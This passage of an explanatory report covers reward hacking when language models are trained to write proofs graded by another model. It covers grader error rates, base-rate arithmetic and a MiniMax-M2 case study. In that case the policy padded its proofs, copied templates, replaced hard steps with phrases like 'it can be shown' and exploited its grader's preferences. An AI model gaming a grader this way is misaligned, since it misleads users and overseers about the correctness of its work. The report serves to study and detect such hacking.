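# Detecting reward hacking against an LLM grader when a model is trained to write proofs

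## How is a model trained to write proofs with another model as grader?

Most mathematical proofs are ordinary prose with formulas, in which each statement should follow from those before it. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, can write such proofs, and since 2025 several groups have published ways to improve their proofs with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a numerical reward, and a training algorithm changes the model to make well-rewarded attempts more likely. In the work described here, the reward comes from a second language model that reads and grades the proof.

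*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model trained this way scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human scored 90. The system searched through many candidate proofs, and mathematicians judged the ones it ranked highest. But a model in training can earn more reward either by proving more theorems or by writing text that the grader overrates. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the grades in ways that do not make the proofs more correct.

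### The loop

Training uses a set of problems, usually from mathematical olympiads. For each problem, the policy (the model being trained) writes several separate attempts, called rollouts. The rollouts differ because the policy picks its words partly at random. The training grader (the language model whose score is the reward) then reads and scores every rollout. The algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make the word sequences in higher-scoring rollouts more probable and those in lower-scoring ones less probable, and the process repeats with new problems. Engineers occasionally save a copy of the policy, called a checkpoint, so that they can compare its proofs from different points in training.

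Training produces too many proofs for people to supply the rewards, though they can check a sample. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) sampled 16 rollouts for each of 64 problems, so the grader had to mark 1,024 proofs per batch. In *Proof-RM*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that expert marking takes hours and costs hundreds of dollars for a single olympiad-level question.

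### Why an answer key or a proof checker will not do

Many mathematical problems allow a much simpler reward, which compares the model's final answer with the known one. This has worked well for competitions that ask for a number. It fails for proofs, partly because a right answer can follow from wrong reasoning. Yang and colleagues list recurring errors that researchers have found in models trained this way, such as treating a conjecture as fact after trying a handful of cases, or citing theorems that do not exist. Many problems also have no final answer to compare. For example, the first problem of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad gives the statement and asks only for a proof that the digits of *n*<sup>*k*</sup>, written in base 2*n*, all exceed a given number *d* for every large enough odd *n*.

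Some researchers have tried to keep grading against an answer key by turning proof problems into short-answer ones, for instance by asking for the best constant in an inequality. Yang and colleagues had an undergraduate with modest competition experience guess the answers in three such collections without writing proofs. The student got 84% right on the inequality set with one minute per question, 70% on a set of statements to prove or disprove with five minutes, and 40% on a set that asks for constructions with fifteen. A policy could presumably learn to guess too.

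Proof assistants such as Lean check proofs mechanically and guarantee that any proof that compiles is correct. But they accept only proofs in a formal language, in which every step has an exact syntax, so a proof written in English would have to be translated first. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) describes automatic translation as brittle and still extremely hard. Even if the translator is good, it may fill a gap while translating, and the assistant then certifies a proof that the policy never wrote.

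### From scores to an update

How far does one score move the policy? A common recipe is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which a DeepSeek team introduced in 2024 and which QED-Nano and DeepSeekMath-V2 both use. It compares each rollout only with the other rollouts on the same problem. If the scores are *r*<sub>1</sub>, …, *r*<sub>G</sub>, the advantage of rollout *i* is

*A*<sub>i</sub> = (*r*<sub>i</sub> − group mean) / (group standard deviation).

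A positive advantage makes the model more likely to produce that rollout in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. The effect is stronger when the advantage has a larger absolute value.

In this example, four proofs receive scores of 7, 2, 2 and 1, so the mean is 3. The squared distances from the mean are 16, 1, 1 and 4, which average 5.5, so the standard deviation is about 2.35. Proof A, which received the 7, is wrong and deserved a 1.

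| Proof | Grader's score | Advantage | Deserved score | Advantage it should have had |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 1.71 | 1 | −1 |
| B | 2 | −0.43 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 2 | −0.43 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 1 | −0.85 | 1 | −1 |

The largest update in the group makes the wrong proof, A, more likely. The grader's single mistake also reverses the sign of the update for B and C, so the policy learns to avoid the better attempts. Because one number applies to the whole rollout, the update reinforces the false step in A along with the sound sentences around it.

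(The exact figures depend on convention, as *OR Else* (2026) points out. Dividing the sum of squares by three instead of four would give A an advantage of about 1.48.)

Adding one point to every proof's score doesn't change the formula's result, since the mean also rises by one. A grader's generosity therefore does harm only when it favours some proofs over others. For this reason, Qu and colleagues tested candidate graders by subtracting each problem's mean score and measuring how far the remaining differences were from those of a trusted marker. On problems like those in their training set, the grader they chose was off by 1.19 points on average, with a stronger model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, as the trusted marker.

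A drawback of dividing by the standard deviation is that it enlarges small differences. Scores of 3, 2, 2 and 2 give the best proof an advantage of 1.73, slightly more than the 7 earned above, even though a one-point difference may just be noise in the grading. In *MaxProof*, a report on training the MiniMax-M3 model, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore discard any group whose standard deviation falls below a threshold. If all the scores are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. This is one reason to sample many rollouts. With 16 per problem, Qu and colleagues found that only 2 to 3% of problems had no successful rollout.

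### What the grader reads and what it returns

A grader needs at least the problem and the proof. Many teams also provide a reference solution, which is a known correct proof for comparison, and a rubric, which assigns points to particular steps. The grading prompt in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) includes all four, with notes that the reference may not be the only valid solution and that the rubric is "advisory guidance, not a script".

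For example, Ma and colleagues give a rubric for proving that a certain polynomial has a nonreal root. A proof earns one point for reducing the problem to a simpler case, two for a counting argument, two for deducing that a related polynomial has two consecutive zero coefficients, and two for a lemma that such a polynomial cannot have all its roots real and distinct. A proof that stops after the counting argument gets at most 3 points, and stating theorems without using them earns nothing. A language model wrote this rubric and the others in the collection from reference solutions. Experts judged about 85% of the rubrics reasonable and of high quality, so some of a grader's mistakes may come from the rubric.

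Rubrics still help, especially with wrong proofs that might otherwise pass. Without a rubric or a reference solution, OpenAI's o3 model gave proofs 0.92 points more on average than human experts did. With both, the average excess nearly disappeared. For the weakest proofs, which the experts had marked 0 to 2, the excess without either aid was 1.7 points. Most of the improvement came from the rubric. Adding a reference solution to the rubric made o3 slightly more accurate but several other models less accurate. Similarly, when Qu and colleagues gave their own, smaller grader a reference solution, its error rose from 1.19 to 1.26.

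The grader's output also varies. It may be a whole number from 0 to 7 (the olympiad scale), a score between 0 and 1, a true-or-false judgment, or a verdict with a list of errors. Chen and colleagues trained one of their models to return the last of these, with four possible verdicts from "no errors" to "fundamentally wrong". They argue that a model can learn to predict a mark from the look of a proof without being able to locate its errors, whereas a model that lists errors has to make claims that someone can check. The training update uses only a number, but the written assessment is useful to people who later inspect the proof.

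Three published systems differ in most of these choices:

- In DeepSeekMath-V2 the grader sees only the problem, the proof and general instructions, on the reasoning that people can find faults in a proof without a model answer and that open problems have none. It lists the issues it finds and then gives 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for a fatally flawed one. Shao and colleagues trained this grader on proofs that experts had scored, with a further model to check that the reported issues exist.
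- QED-Nano is a small model of 4 billion parameters, and its grader is GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that the team used as it was. The grader follows a 0 to 7 rubric that Gemini 3 Pro wrote for each problem, and it sees no reference solution. Qu and colleagues chose it because it marked about as well as larger candidates and much faster.
- For MiniMax-M3, Chen and colleagues have three judges mark each proof from 0 to 7, two with a rubric and one without, and take the lowest mark as the reward. They adopted this caution after a run for the earlier M2 model, with a single judge, had ended in reward hacking.

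### Why some teams want marks out of seven

Ma and colleagues make the most detailed case for a fine scale. They collected 435 model-written proofs of 145 competition problems, had experts mark them from 0 to 7, and looked for the grader whose marks came closest to the experts'. The closest, ProofGrader, gives o3 the reference solution and the rubric and combines five independent runs. They then had different graders pick the best of 16 proofs for each of 29 further problems. ProofGrader's choices averaged 4.14 by human marks, compared with 2.48 for a grader that could only label proofs correct or incorrect. Picking the best proof every time would have averaged 4.62.

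A binary (yes-or-no) grader cannot rank two proofs that both pass or both fail. On the poster for the paper, Ma and colleagues show a solution to a 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problem that an expert marked 6 out of 7. The fine-grained grader also gave it 6, while the binary one rejected it over small errors. In training, this matters most on hard problems, where a binary grader may fail all sixteen rollouts and leave the policy nothing to learn from.

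Still, the gap between 2.48 and 4.14 overstates the effect of the scale alone, because the binary grader also lacked the rubric and the five runs. Picking the best of 16 finished proofs is also a much easier test of the grader than training, in which the policy adapts to the grader over hundreds of updates.

The drawback of the finer scale is noise. Even with five runs combined, ProofGrader differs from the expert mark by 0.93 points on average. A single run is within one point of the expert mark about three-quarters of the time. Human markers do better, but when more than one of them marked the same proof, they still agreed to within a point only 87.5% of the time. So when the proofs in a group differ by only a point or so in quality, their order may be largely accidental, and dividing by the standard deviation then gives these accidental differences as much weight in training as large,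 real ones.

### False positives and false negatives

Unlike random noise, systematic grading errors don't tend to average out over many groups. A false positive is a wrong or incomplete proof that the grader accepts, and a false negative is a correct proof that it rejects. On a 0 to 7 scale, these definitions depend on which mark counts as acceptance. When Ma and colleagues examined cases where ProofGrader disagreed with the experts, they found that it gave too much credit to proofs that mirrored the structure of the rubric or used sophisticated machinery, even when central claims were false. A policy can learn to produce both features.

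Chen and colleagues consider false positives more dangerous, because the policy learns to imitate a wrong proof that was accepted, while rejecting a correct one usually loses only one candidate among many. This slightly understates the harm of false negatives. If proof A in the table had been correct and had received a 1 by mistake, its advantage would have been −1, and training would have pushed the policy away from correct mathematics. But a kind of proof that is wrongly rejected becomes rarer, and so does the error, while a kind that is wrongly accepted becomes more common and raises the average score, so the training curve looks like progress. Telling this apart from real progress requires a re-grader, which is a person or another model that marks the same proofs without its marks counting as reward.

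Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when this feedback increases *q*, the share of accepted responses that are wrong. They assume a fixed grader that accepts or rejects each response and never rejects a correct one. Under idealised, noise-free training, *q* grows exactly when the sum of two terms is positive. The first term is never negative and, other things equal, increases with *q*, because more of the reward then comes from accepted errors. The second depends on how the model generalises. It is positive if the parameter changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct responses, and negative if they favour correct responses over accepted errors. If the second term is negative enough to outweigh the first, *q* falls, so this kind of training risks amplifying accepted errors but does not always do so.

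*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) tests whether training merely inherits a grader's false positives or amplifies them, and finds that the answer depends on the set-up. Hacking increased when the exploitable error worked on more prompts, although the direction of the drift varied with the size of the training steps. The effect disappeared when every prompt had its own copy of the model. The graders in that study were programs, not language models, but the same effect could occur in proof writing, because the model uses one set of parameters for every problem and a confident phrase can hide a missing step in almost any proof.

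## When does a grader's mistake count as reward hacking?

A wrong proof with a high score is not yet evidence that the policy has hacked its reward. Such a proof can arise in four ways:

- The grader makes mistakes at some steady rate, whoever writes the proofs.
- Someone picked the proof for its high score, and the score was high by luck.
- The problem or the rubric has a fault, so even a careful grader rewards the wrong thing.
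- Training has taught the policy to write what the grader misses.

A grader's mistake counts as reward hacking only if the policy has learned what the grader misses. Other mistakes also make the score wrong, but training did not cause them.

Reward hacking doesn't require intent. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) describes it as exploiting weaknesses in the reward's specification instead of doing the task. A policy can learn to do this without any notion of a grader, because the training update reinforces whatever scored well, including text that the policy first wrote by accident.

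### Why a pile of wrong proofs proves little

Suppose a grader accepts 90% of correct proofs and 10% of wrong ones, and the problems are so hard that only 5% of the policy's proofs are correct. Out of 1,000 proofs, the grader accepts 45 of the 50 correct ones and 95 of the 950 wrong ones. So 45 of the 140 accepted proofs, or 32%, are correct. Someone who re-marks the accepted proofs will find that about two-thirds are wrong, even if the policy was never trained against this grader.

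Now suppose that after training the policy is still right 5% of the time, but the grader accepts 40% of its wrong proofs. The grader then accepts 45 correct proofs and 380 wrong ones, so only about 11% of the accepted proofs are correct. The average reward has tripled, but the policy proves no more theorems. The evidence for hacking is the increase in the share of wrong proofs that the grader accepts, from 10% to 40%.

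The 11% alone would not be evidence of reward hacking, because harder problems have a similar effect. If the policy is right only 1% of the time and the grader is as accurate as it was at first, then out of 1,000 proofs the grader accepts 9 correct ones and 99 wrong ones, so 8% of the accepted proofs are correct. The table applies the same arithmetic to five situations, in all of which the grader accepts 90% of correct proofs.

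| Situation | Policy is right | Wrong proofs accepted | All proofs accepted | Correct among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% | 14% | 32% |
| Hacking, no better mathematics | 5% | 40% | 42.5% | 11% |
| Harder problems, no hacking | 1% | 10% | 10.8% | 8% |
| Better mathematics, no hacking | 20% | 10% | 26% | 69% |
| Both | 20% | 40% | 50% | 36% |

An auditor therefore needs to know how often, before training, the grader accepted the same model's wrong proofs on the same kind of problem. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, build such a baseline into their definition of an exploit. They trained a small model on problems with whole-number answers, with language models as judges. Every ten steps they measured what share of its outputs were wrong, accepted by the judge, and of a known degenerate type, such as an answer that consists of a single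 opening brace. They count a type as exploited only if its share is at least five percentage points above its value at step 0 in two measurements in a row. This excludes mistakes the judge was already making at the start, as well as one-off spikes. These judges only compared final answers, but the same rule works for proofs.

### How often graders err before anyone trains against them

The 10% in the example is optimistic for hard proofs, and the figure also depends heavily on the prompt. For *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, a team at NVIDIA had Qwen3-30B judge 204 competition proofs that people had already marked, and took the majority of five verdicts. Only 18% of the proofs it accepted were correct with a general-purpose prompt, compared with 58% with a stricter prompt from a system built to solve olympiad problems. The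 share of correct proofs that passed fell from 99.9% to 87.1% with the stricter prompt, but these figures imply that it also let through only about a seventh as many wrong ones. So a team that rewords its grading prompt in the middle of a run can no longer use its old baseline.

The NVIDIA team also ran into the base-rate problem in practice. They asked GPT-5 to judge 48 proofs that a weaker model, GPT-OSS, had written for two hard problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. All 48 were wrong, and GPT-5 accepted seven. Its judgments were therefore 85% accurate, yet every proof it accepted was wrong. Neither a reference solution nor a majority vote over five judgments fixed this. The team had not trained GPT-OSS against GPT-5, so these were ordinary grading errors.

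*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports larger error rates. It tested 11 models on 888 model-written proofs of undergraduate and doctoral-exam problems. Experts had checked the proofs step by step. The table shows five of the models. Its last two columns are calculations that assume a policy is right 5% or 50% of the time.

| Grader | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs accepted | Correct among accepted, policy right 5% | Correct among accepted, policy right 50% |
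|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 26.7% | 13% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 29.4% | 12% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.0% | 51.0% | 9% | 65% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.2% | 61.3% | 8% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 62.1% | 8% | 61% |

These rates are probably higher than in a typical training run, because Kong and colleagues kept proofs on which a grader's repeated verdicts had disagreed and dropped those that were easy to judge. But a policy in training also moves towards proofs that are hard to fault, so the rates may be a reasonable guide to those later in a run.

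Graders also sometimes reach the correct verdict for the wrong reason. When Kong and colleagues counted the rejection of an invalid proof as correct only if the grader's explanation also matched the experts' analysis, the average rate of correct rejections fell by 12.3 percentage points. If a grader used in training rejects a proof for a harmless omission and overlooks a false lemma, a policy that learns to fill the omission will start to pass with the false lemma still in place.

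Results are similar for research-level mathematics. In *LemmaBench* (2026), experts confirmed between 67 and 83% of the proofs that a language-model judge had accepted. The other 17 to 33% were wrong, even though the evaluation involved no training against the judge.

Choosing the grader with the best measured accuracy only partly avoids these problems, because accuracy on a fixed collection of proofs can come from surface features. The NVIDIA team showed this on a public set of marked proofs with a rule that ignores the mathematics. The rule classifies a proof as correct only if it contains three hyphens in a row and the problem doesn't contain the word "triangle". It was right 65% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-4.1. It works because the models in the collection often fail at geometry, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, separate sections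 with three hyphens. A grader that had learned such a cue would do well in a test before training and then fail quickly during training, since the policy would only have to add hyphens.

Human marks are imperfect too, which limits how precisely anyone can measure a baseline. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and had two experts mark each of the 48 resulting solutions from 0 to 7. The experts gave the same mark 58% of the time and were within a point of each other 85% of the time. Their quadratic weighted kappa, a common measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.76. None of the 20 language models in the study agreed that well with the expert marks. Human marking is therefore still the better reference, but an apparent rise from 10% to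 12% in the share of wrong proofs accepted may well be due to inconsistent marking.

### Lucky scores and blind spots

Selection can fill a list of top-scoring proofs with wrong ones even if the grader rarely errs. If a policy writes 16 wrong proofs of the same theorem, and the grader independently accepts each with probability 10%, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9<sup>16</sup>, or 81%. A team that looks only at the best-scoring attempt on each problem will therefore find a wrong proof that passed on most of the problems the policy can't solve. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest average score has the same effect, but it is weaker because averaging over many proofs removes most of the luck.

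*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a simple model that separates luck from hacking. It writes the judge's score as

*J* = *r*<sub>true</sub> + *B* + *ε*,

where *r*<sub>true</sub> is the score the response deserves, *B* is the judge's bias towards features such as length, and *ε* is noise in the evaluation. Picking the highest scores favours responses with a large *ε*. Reward hacking means that the average of *B* over the policy's responses grows during training. A grader can have a large bias from the start without any hacking, as long as the policy does not move towards what the grader overrates.

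Grading the same proof again is therefore an easy way to test whether a high mark was luck. The mark will usually drop if it came from noise, but will tend to stay high if it came from a bias in the grader. Ordinary language-model graders repeatedly accepted the same invalid proofs in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), which used 10 invalid and 11 valid proofs.

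Kong and colleagues' figures also support this. On 94 held-out proofs, a grader they trained accepted 23% of the invalid ones in a single pass. When they required eight separate passes to all approve a proof, the rate fell to 15%. If every pass had an independent 23% chance of missing the error, fewer than one invalid proof in 100,000 would have survived all eight. So about two-thirds of this grader's false positives came from systematic mistakes that repeated grading doesn't remove, although the sample is small.

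A grading mistake that persists after re-grading isn't enough to establish reward hacking. The graders in both studies had blind spots before any policy was trained against them, so the auditor still has to check whether the policy's proofs fall into those blind spots more often than they did before training.

### Faults in the problem or the rubric

Sometimes the grader works correctly but the task is flawed. A misprint can make a theorem trivial, and a valid proof of the misprinted statement then looks like cheating to anyone who has the original in mind. A rubric can award points for a step that isn't needed or doesn't work. A task that checks only a short answer rewards guessing, as Yang and colleagues' student showed.

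Unstated assumptions can have the same effect. One proof in the step-level study inverted the diagonal entries of a matrix one by one. The problem described the matrix as positive semidefinite, which allows zeros on the diagonal, and zero has no inverse. A strict grading agent therefore marked the proof as flawed. The human expert accepted it because matrices of this kind normally have positive diagonals. Neither had misread the proof. If a lenient training grader had accepted it and a strict re-grader had rejected it, the acceptance would have looked like a false positive and might have been counted as a hack.

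A fault in the task should affect the grade whoever writes the proof. If the untrained model earned the same undeserved points on the same problem, training did not cause the error.

A policy can learn to exploit a fault in the grading. Suppose several rubrics give two points for naming a certain lemma, whether or not the proof applies it. If the policy learns to name the lemma in every proof, it raises its reward without improving its mathematics. This is reward hacking, even though the grader followed its instructions. Because the fix is to improve the rubric rather than the grader, it's useful to identify which one failed.

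### An experiment with known answers

In proof writing, true error rates can only be estimated. Moya and colleagues avoided this difficulty with a toy task in which a program can check every answer exactly. Each prompt contains six digits and a rule that replaces every digit with a pair of digits, so the answer has twelve digits. The verifier that gives the reward checks only the last two. The prompt also includes a hint that has the correct last two digits but a mistake in the first ten, so copying it earns the full reward for a wrong answer.

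The experiment began by fine-tuning a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and answers that the verifier rejects. The model was then trained with GRPO for 20 rounds in each of five runs. On test prompts, average acceptance rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2%, and all five runs showed both changes. Fine-tuning on a different mixture gave the same pattern, with correctness falling from 31.2% to 0.5%.

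Before reinforcement learning, the verifier already accepted 56% of the wrong answers, because fine-tuning had taught the policy to copy hints. After reinforcement learning, it accepted 99%. The verifier had not changed, so the whole increase came from what the policy wrote.

This is a toy task with known answers, far from proof writing. The verifier is a short program with one obvious flaw, whereas a language model that grades proofs has many small, irregular ones. The policy had also seen the exploit in its fine-tuning data, so the experiment shows that reinforcement learning can amplify an exploit until the policy does almost nothing else, but not that a policy will discover one.

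Moya and colleagues use these terms differently. They call every accepted wrong answer a "hack", including the verifier's ordinary errors before training. They reserve "reward hacking" for cases where reward rises and correctness falls, so the term excludes a policy that improves at the task and learns to exploit the verifier in the same run.

The paper also proves that nobody can detect reward hacking from the training logs alone. Imagine two worlds with the same verifier, the same starting model and the same random draws. In one world every accepted answer is correct, and in the other some are wrong. Training uses only the verifier's verdicts, so the model writes the same answers and receives the same rewards and updates in both worlds. The logs are therefore identical, and any alarm computed from them either goes off in both worlds, which is a false alarm in the first, or goes off in neither,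 which misses the hacks in the second.

The argument applies to monitors whose only information about correctness is the verifier's verdicts. Someone who knows mathematics can rule out one of the two worlds by reading the proofs, but a team can't do so from a smooth reward curve or a low training loss.

### When the proofs improve too

Hacking is easy to recognise when correctness collapses, but harder when the policy learns mathematics and the grader's blind spots at the same time, as it may in a real run. In the last row of the first table, training has raised the policy's success rate from 5% to 20% and the acceptance of its wrong proofs from 10% to 40%. Out of 1,000 proofs, the grader now accepts 180 correct ones and 320 wrong ones. The share of accepted proofs that are correct has risen slightly, from 32% to 36%, so an auditor who looks only at accepted proofs would conclude that the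 policy is improving, which is partly true. But total acceptance has risen by 36 points, from 14% to 50%, and it would have reached only 26% if the grader still accepted 10% of wrong proofs. So 12 of those points came from better mathematics and 24 from hacking.

How this mixture changes during training can depend on where it starts. Let *p* be the share of all answers that the verifier accepts, and *q*, as before, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the verifier accepts every correct answer, the share of all answers that are correct is *p*(1 − *q*). This share can rise even while *q* rises, if *p* grows fast enough. Moya and colleagues simulated training on a simple choice problem without a language model. When 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start, correctness rose along with reward throughout the simulation. At 50%, correctness fell from the beginning. At 30%, it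 rose and then fell, so an early check would have shown real progress before the decline.

Experiments with language-model graders show a similar pattern. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a model was trained on grade-school word problems, with a small language model judging its answers. Its accuracy peaked early, but the judge's scores kept rising sharply as the model filled its answers with superfluous brackets and HTML tags, which the judge rewarded.

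*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found the mixture in less crude answers to medical and science questions. A policy trained with a weak grader peaked at step 200, whereas one trained with a stronger grader was still improving at the end. For medical questions, the study also had stronger models judge whether answers deserved the rubric points that the weak grader had newly begun to award. The share judged undeserved started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points for policies of three different sizes. Much of the initial 39% may be ordinary error, so the rise is better evidence of hacking. The stronger models judged the rest of the new points deserved, so the policies were also getting better.

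Unlike in the toy task, wrong proofs differ in how wrong they are. Before training, a typical failed attempt might check three small cases and declare the theorem proved. Later, it might be a nearly complete argument with one gap. A grader will miss that gap more often than the earlier error, so the share of wrong proofs it accepts can rise from 10% to 40% partly because the wrong proofs have improved. To allow for this, an auditor can compare early and late proofs of equal quality on the same problems. If experts give both sets 2 out of 7, but the training grader gives the early proofs 2.5 on average and the late ones 5, better mathematics can't explain the difference.

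## What happened in the MiniMax-M2 proof-training run?

The most detailed published case of reward hacking in proof training comes from the Chinese company MiniMax. While working on its M2 models, the company ran a long training experiment on proof problems with a single language model as grader. The training metrics looked healthy for the first several hundred steps, but when the team analysed the proofs more closely, they found that the policy had picked up habits that earned points without improving the mathematics. Chen and colleagues describe the run in their paper on the later M3 model, and their company blog post gives figures and definitions that the paper lacks.

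### One grader and one rubric

In the M2 run, the training grader marked each proof against one rubric, with a full score of 1.0. Chen and colleagues don't report the grading model, the number of problems, or the total length of the run.

The policy learned through CISPO, MiniMax's own training algorithm. It computes each proof's advantage as GRPO does, then goes through the proof token by token (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives each one the weight

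clip(*ρ*, 1 − *ε*<sub>low</sub>, 1 + *ε*<sub>high</sub>) × *A*.

Here *A* is the advantage of the whole proof, and *ρ* is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the proof. "Clip" keeps this ratio within fixed limits. Some older methods drop a token from the update once its ratio leaves the limits, whereas CISPO keeps the token with a capped weight. A proof's reward therefore also affects the probability of its headings and opening words. If proofs that begin with "We are given" score slightly above the rest, the phrase can become more common even if it doesn't influence the grader.

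Chen and colleagues published little evidence about the scores. They print one figure from the run, with four panels. In the text, they describe the first panel as the score on a private set of problems under the training grader, and say it rises. In the caption, they call it the false-positive rate, and the blog post supports the caption. If the caption is right, they have published no score curve, and only their description supports the claim that the metrics looked healthy.

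### How the proofs changed

The changes in the proofs are better documented. The table combines the figures from the paper and the post. "Visible" length excludes the hidden thinking that the policy writes before the proof.

| Measure | Early in the run | Late in the run |
|---|---|---|
| Visible length | about 3,500 characters | about 10,000 characters |
| Proofs that open with "To prove" or "To solve" | about 80% | about 10% |
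| Proofs that open with "We are given" | about 10% | about 90% |
| Proofs with template features such as "Step N" headings | not stated | 70–80% |
| Samples scored at least 0.7 in training and at most 0.3 by a re-grader | about 2.9% | about 8.0% |

Chen and colleagues sort their findings into four patterns. They call the growth in length "length bias" and report that the hidden thinking grew even faster than the visible proofs. They attribute this bias to a long proof matching more of the rubric's keywords and making it harder for a single grader to notice a missing argument. Length is an ambiguous sign of reward hacking, though, because a proof also gets longer when its author fills in gaps.

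"Format hacking" is their name for the spread of a fixed template with an opening such as "We are given", numbered step headings, a "Verification" section and a final-answer block. According to the paper's text, more than 80% of outputs follow this template by the end of the run, while the blog post and the paper's discussion of the figure both give 70 to 80%. The difference is small, but the two numbers can't both be right if the larger one refers to the whole template, because proofs with every part of the template can't be more common than its rarest part.

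The "semantic shortcut" affects correctness most directly. The policy began to replace the hard part of an argument with phrases such as "it can be shown" or "after simplification". The grader rarely flagged this, because the surrounding text was correct and contained the expected keywords. Chen and colleagues give no figures for how common this became.

They also give none for "judge-specific preference", meaning that the policy learned the scoring tendencies of its particular grader, such as which phrasings it rewarded and which errors it tended not to penalize. They consider this the most harmful pattern because it can greatly raise the score while the proofs stay the same or get worse. Measuring it would require having the grader score the same argument written in several styles, and they report no such test.

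The changes in length, headings and openings may be one change of style that the team measured three times, although the paper describes the drift as happening "in four independent ways". A proof with more sections is usually longer, and "We are given" is part of the template. The three changes show that the policy's writing became more uniform, which could also happen in a run where the mathematics improved.

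Unlike the other rows of the table, the last row involves a judgment of the mathematics. In the post, Chen and colleagues define the false-positive rate as the share of samples that score high in training but low with an "independent oracle scorer". This is narrower than counting every wrong or incomplete proof that the grader accepted, since a proof that got 1.0 in training and 0.4 from the oracle scorer would not count. Still, it is the only published measure of correctness that covers both an early and a late stage of the run, so the case for hacking depends heavily on how reliable the oracle scorer is.

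### The monitoring dashboard

The team later organised the warning signs into a dashboard of nine signals, meant to catch cases where the training score rises but problem-solving ability does not keep up. The post connects length, templates, openings and hand-waving to the patterns above. It only names the other signals, so their entries in the right-hand column are plausible interpretations.

| Signal | What it could catch |
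|---|---|
| Gap between training and evaluation scores | Gains that don't carry over to other problems |
| Two separate peaks in the distribution of scores | A style that gets nearly full marks while other proofs fail |
| Growth of the visible proof and the hidden thinking | Padding that covers more of the rubric |
| Difference in score between proof problems and other problems | Gains only where a grader has to judge an argument |
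| Spread of structural templates | Imitation of the look of a model solution |
| Convergence on one opening | A move towards the grader's preferred style |
| Frequency of "Wait" and similar self-corrections in the thinking | A change in how often the policy checks its own work |
| Hand-waving phrases | Assertions in place of difficult steps |
| Aggregate hack score | Several weak signs that appear together |

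If the same grader produces both the training and evaluation scores, the gap between them is of limited use for detecting reward hacking. It would reveal a policy that had memorised its training problems. But a policy that had learned to write persuasive proofs should be able to do so on new problems too, so both scores would rise together and the gap would stay small.

Chen and colleagues argue that reward hacking in proof training is often a slow shift in the policy's output, so they track trends instead of waiting for a sudden jump. It is unclear whether the dashboard would have warned them in time. The paper presents it as a tool for monitoring during training, but according to the post, the team built it afterwards to locate problems that had already occurred. They do not publish alarm thresholds or the formula for the aggregate score. They also show no readings from a healthy run, so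 readers cannot estimate how often the dashboard raises a false alarm.

### Thirty proofs with full marks

To check the high scores, Chen and colleagues had an "independent expert judge" re-grade 30 proofs from steps 200 to 250, using the same problem, reference solution and rubric as the training grader. The paper calls the training grader's scores for these proofs perfect, but they averaged 0.99, so not all of them can have been exactly 1. The judge's scores averaged 0.55, and it labelled 17% of the proofs correct (5 proofs), 50% partially correct (15) and 33% incorrect (10).

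These figures imply that the 15 partially correct proofs averaged roughly 0.7, if the five correct proofs got 1 and the ten incorrect ones averaged 0.1. The 0.1 is an assumption based on the four incorrect proofs that the paper prints, which the re-grader scored between 0.05 and 0.1. So half the sample probably consisted of proofs with real content and a significant gap, while a third deserved almost none of the marks they were given. Under the post's definition, only that third, or 10 of the 30 proofs, would count as false positives. Counting the partially correct proofs as well would raise the number to 25.

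A sample of 30 gives only rough percentages, and Chen and colleagues don't explain how they chose it. A bigger problem is that they report no equivalent audit of full-score proofs from the start of the run. By the earlier arithmetic, most of those could have been flawed too. The audit therefore shows that the training scores were far too high by step 200, but the evidence that training made them worse is the rise from 2.9% to 8.0%.

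The paper prints excerpts from four proofs that the training grader gave 1.0, one for each pattern. The excerpt for the semantic shortcut concerns a Russian problem from 2010. The mathematics in the other three is easy enough to check, and it doesn't always support the paper's account.

### The coin problem

The example of length bias is an answer to Problem 5 of the 2010 International Mathematical Olympiad. Six boxes in a row each contain one coin. One kind of move takes a coin from any of the first five boxes and adds two coins to the next box. The other takes a coin from any of the first four boxes and swaps the contents of the next two. The task is to determine whether these moves can empty the first five boxes and leave exactly 2010<sup>2010<sup>2010</sup></sup> coins in the last.

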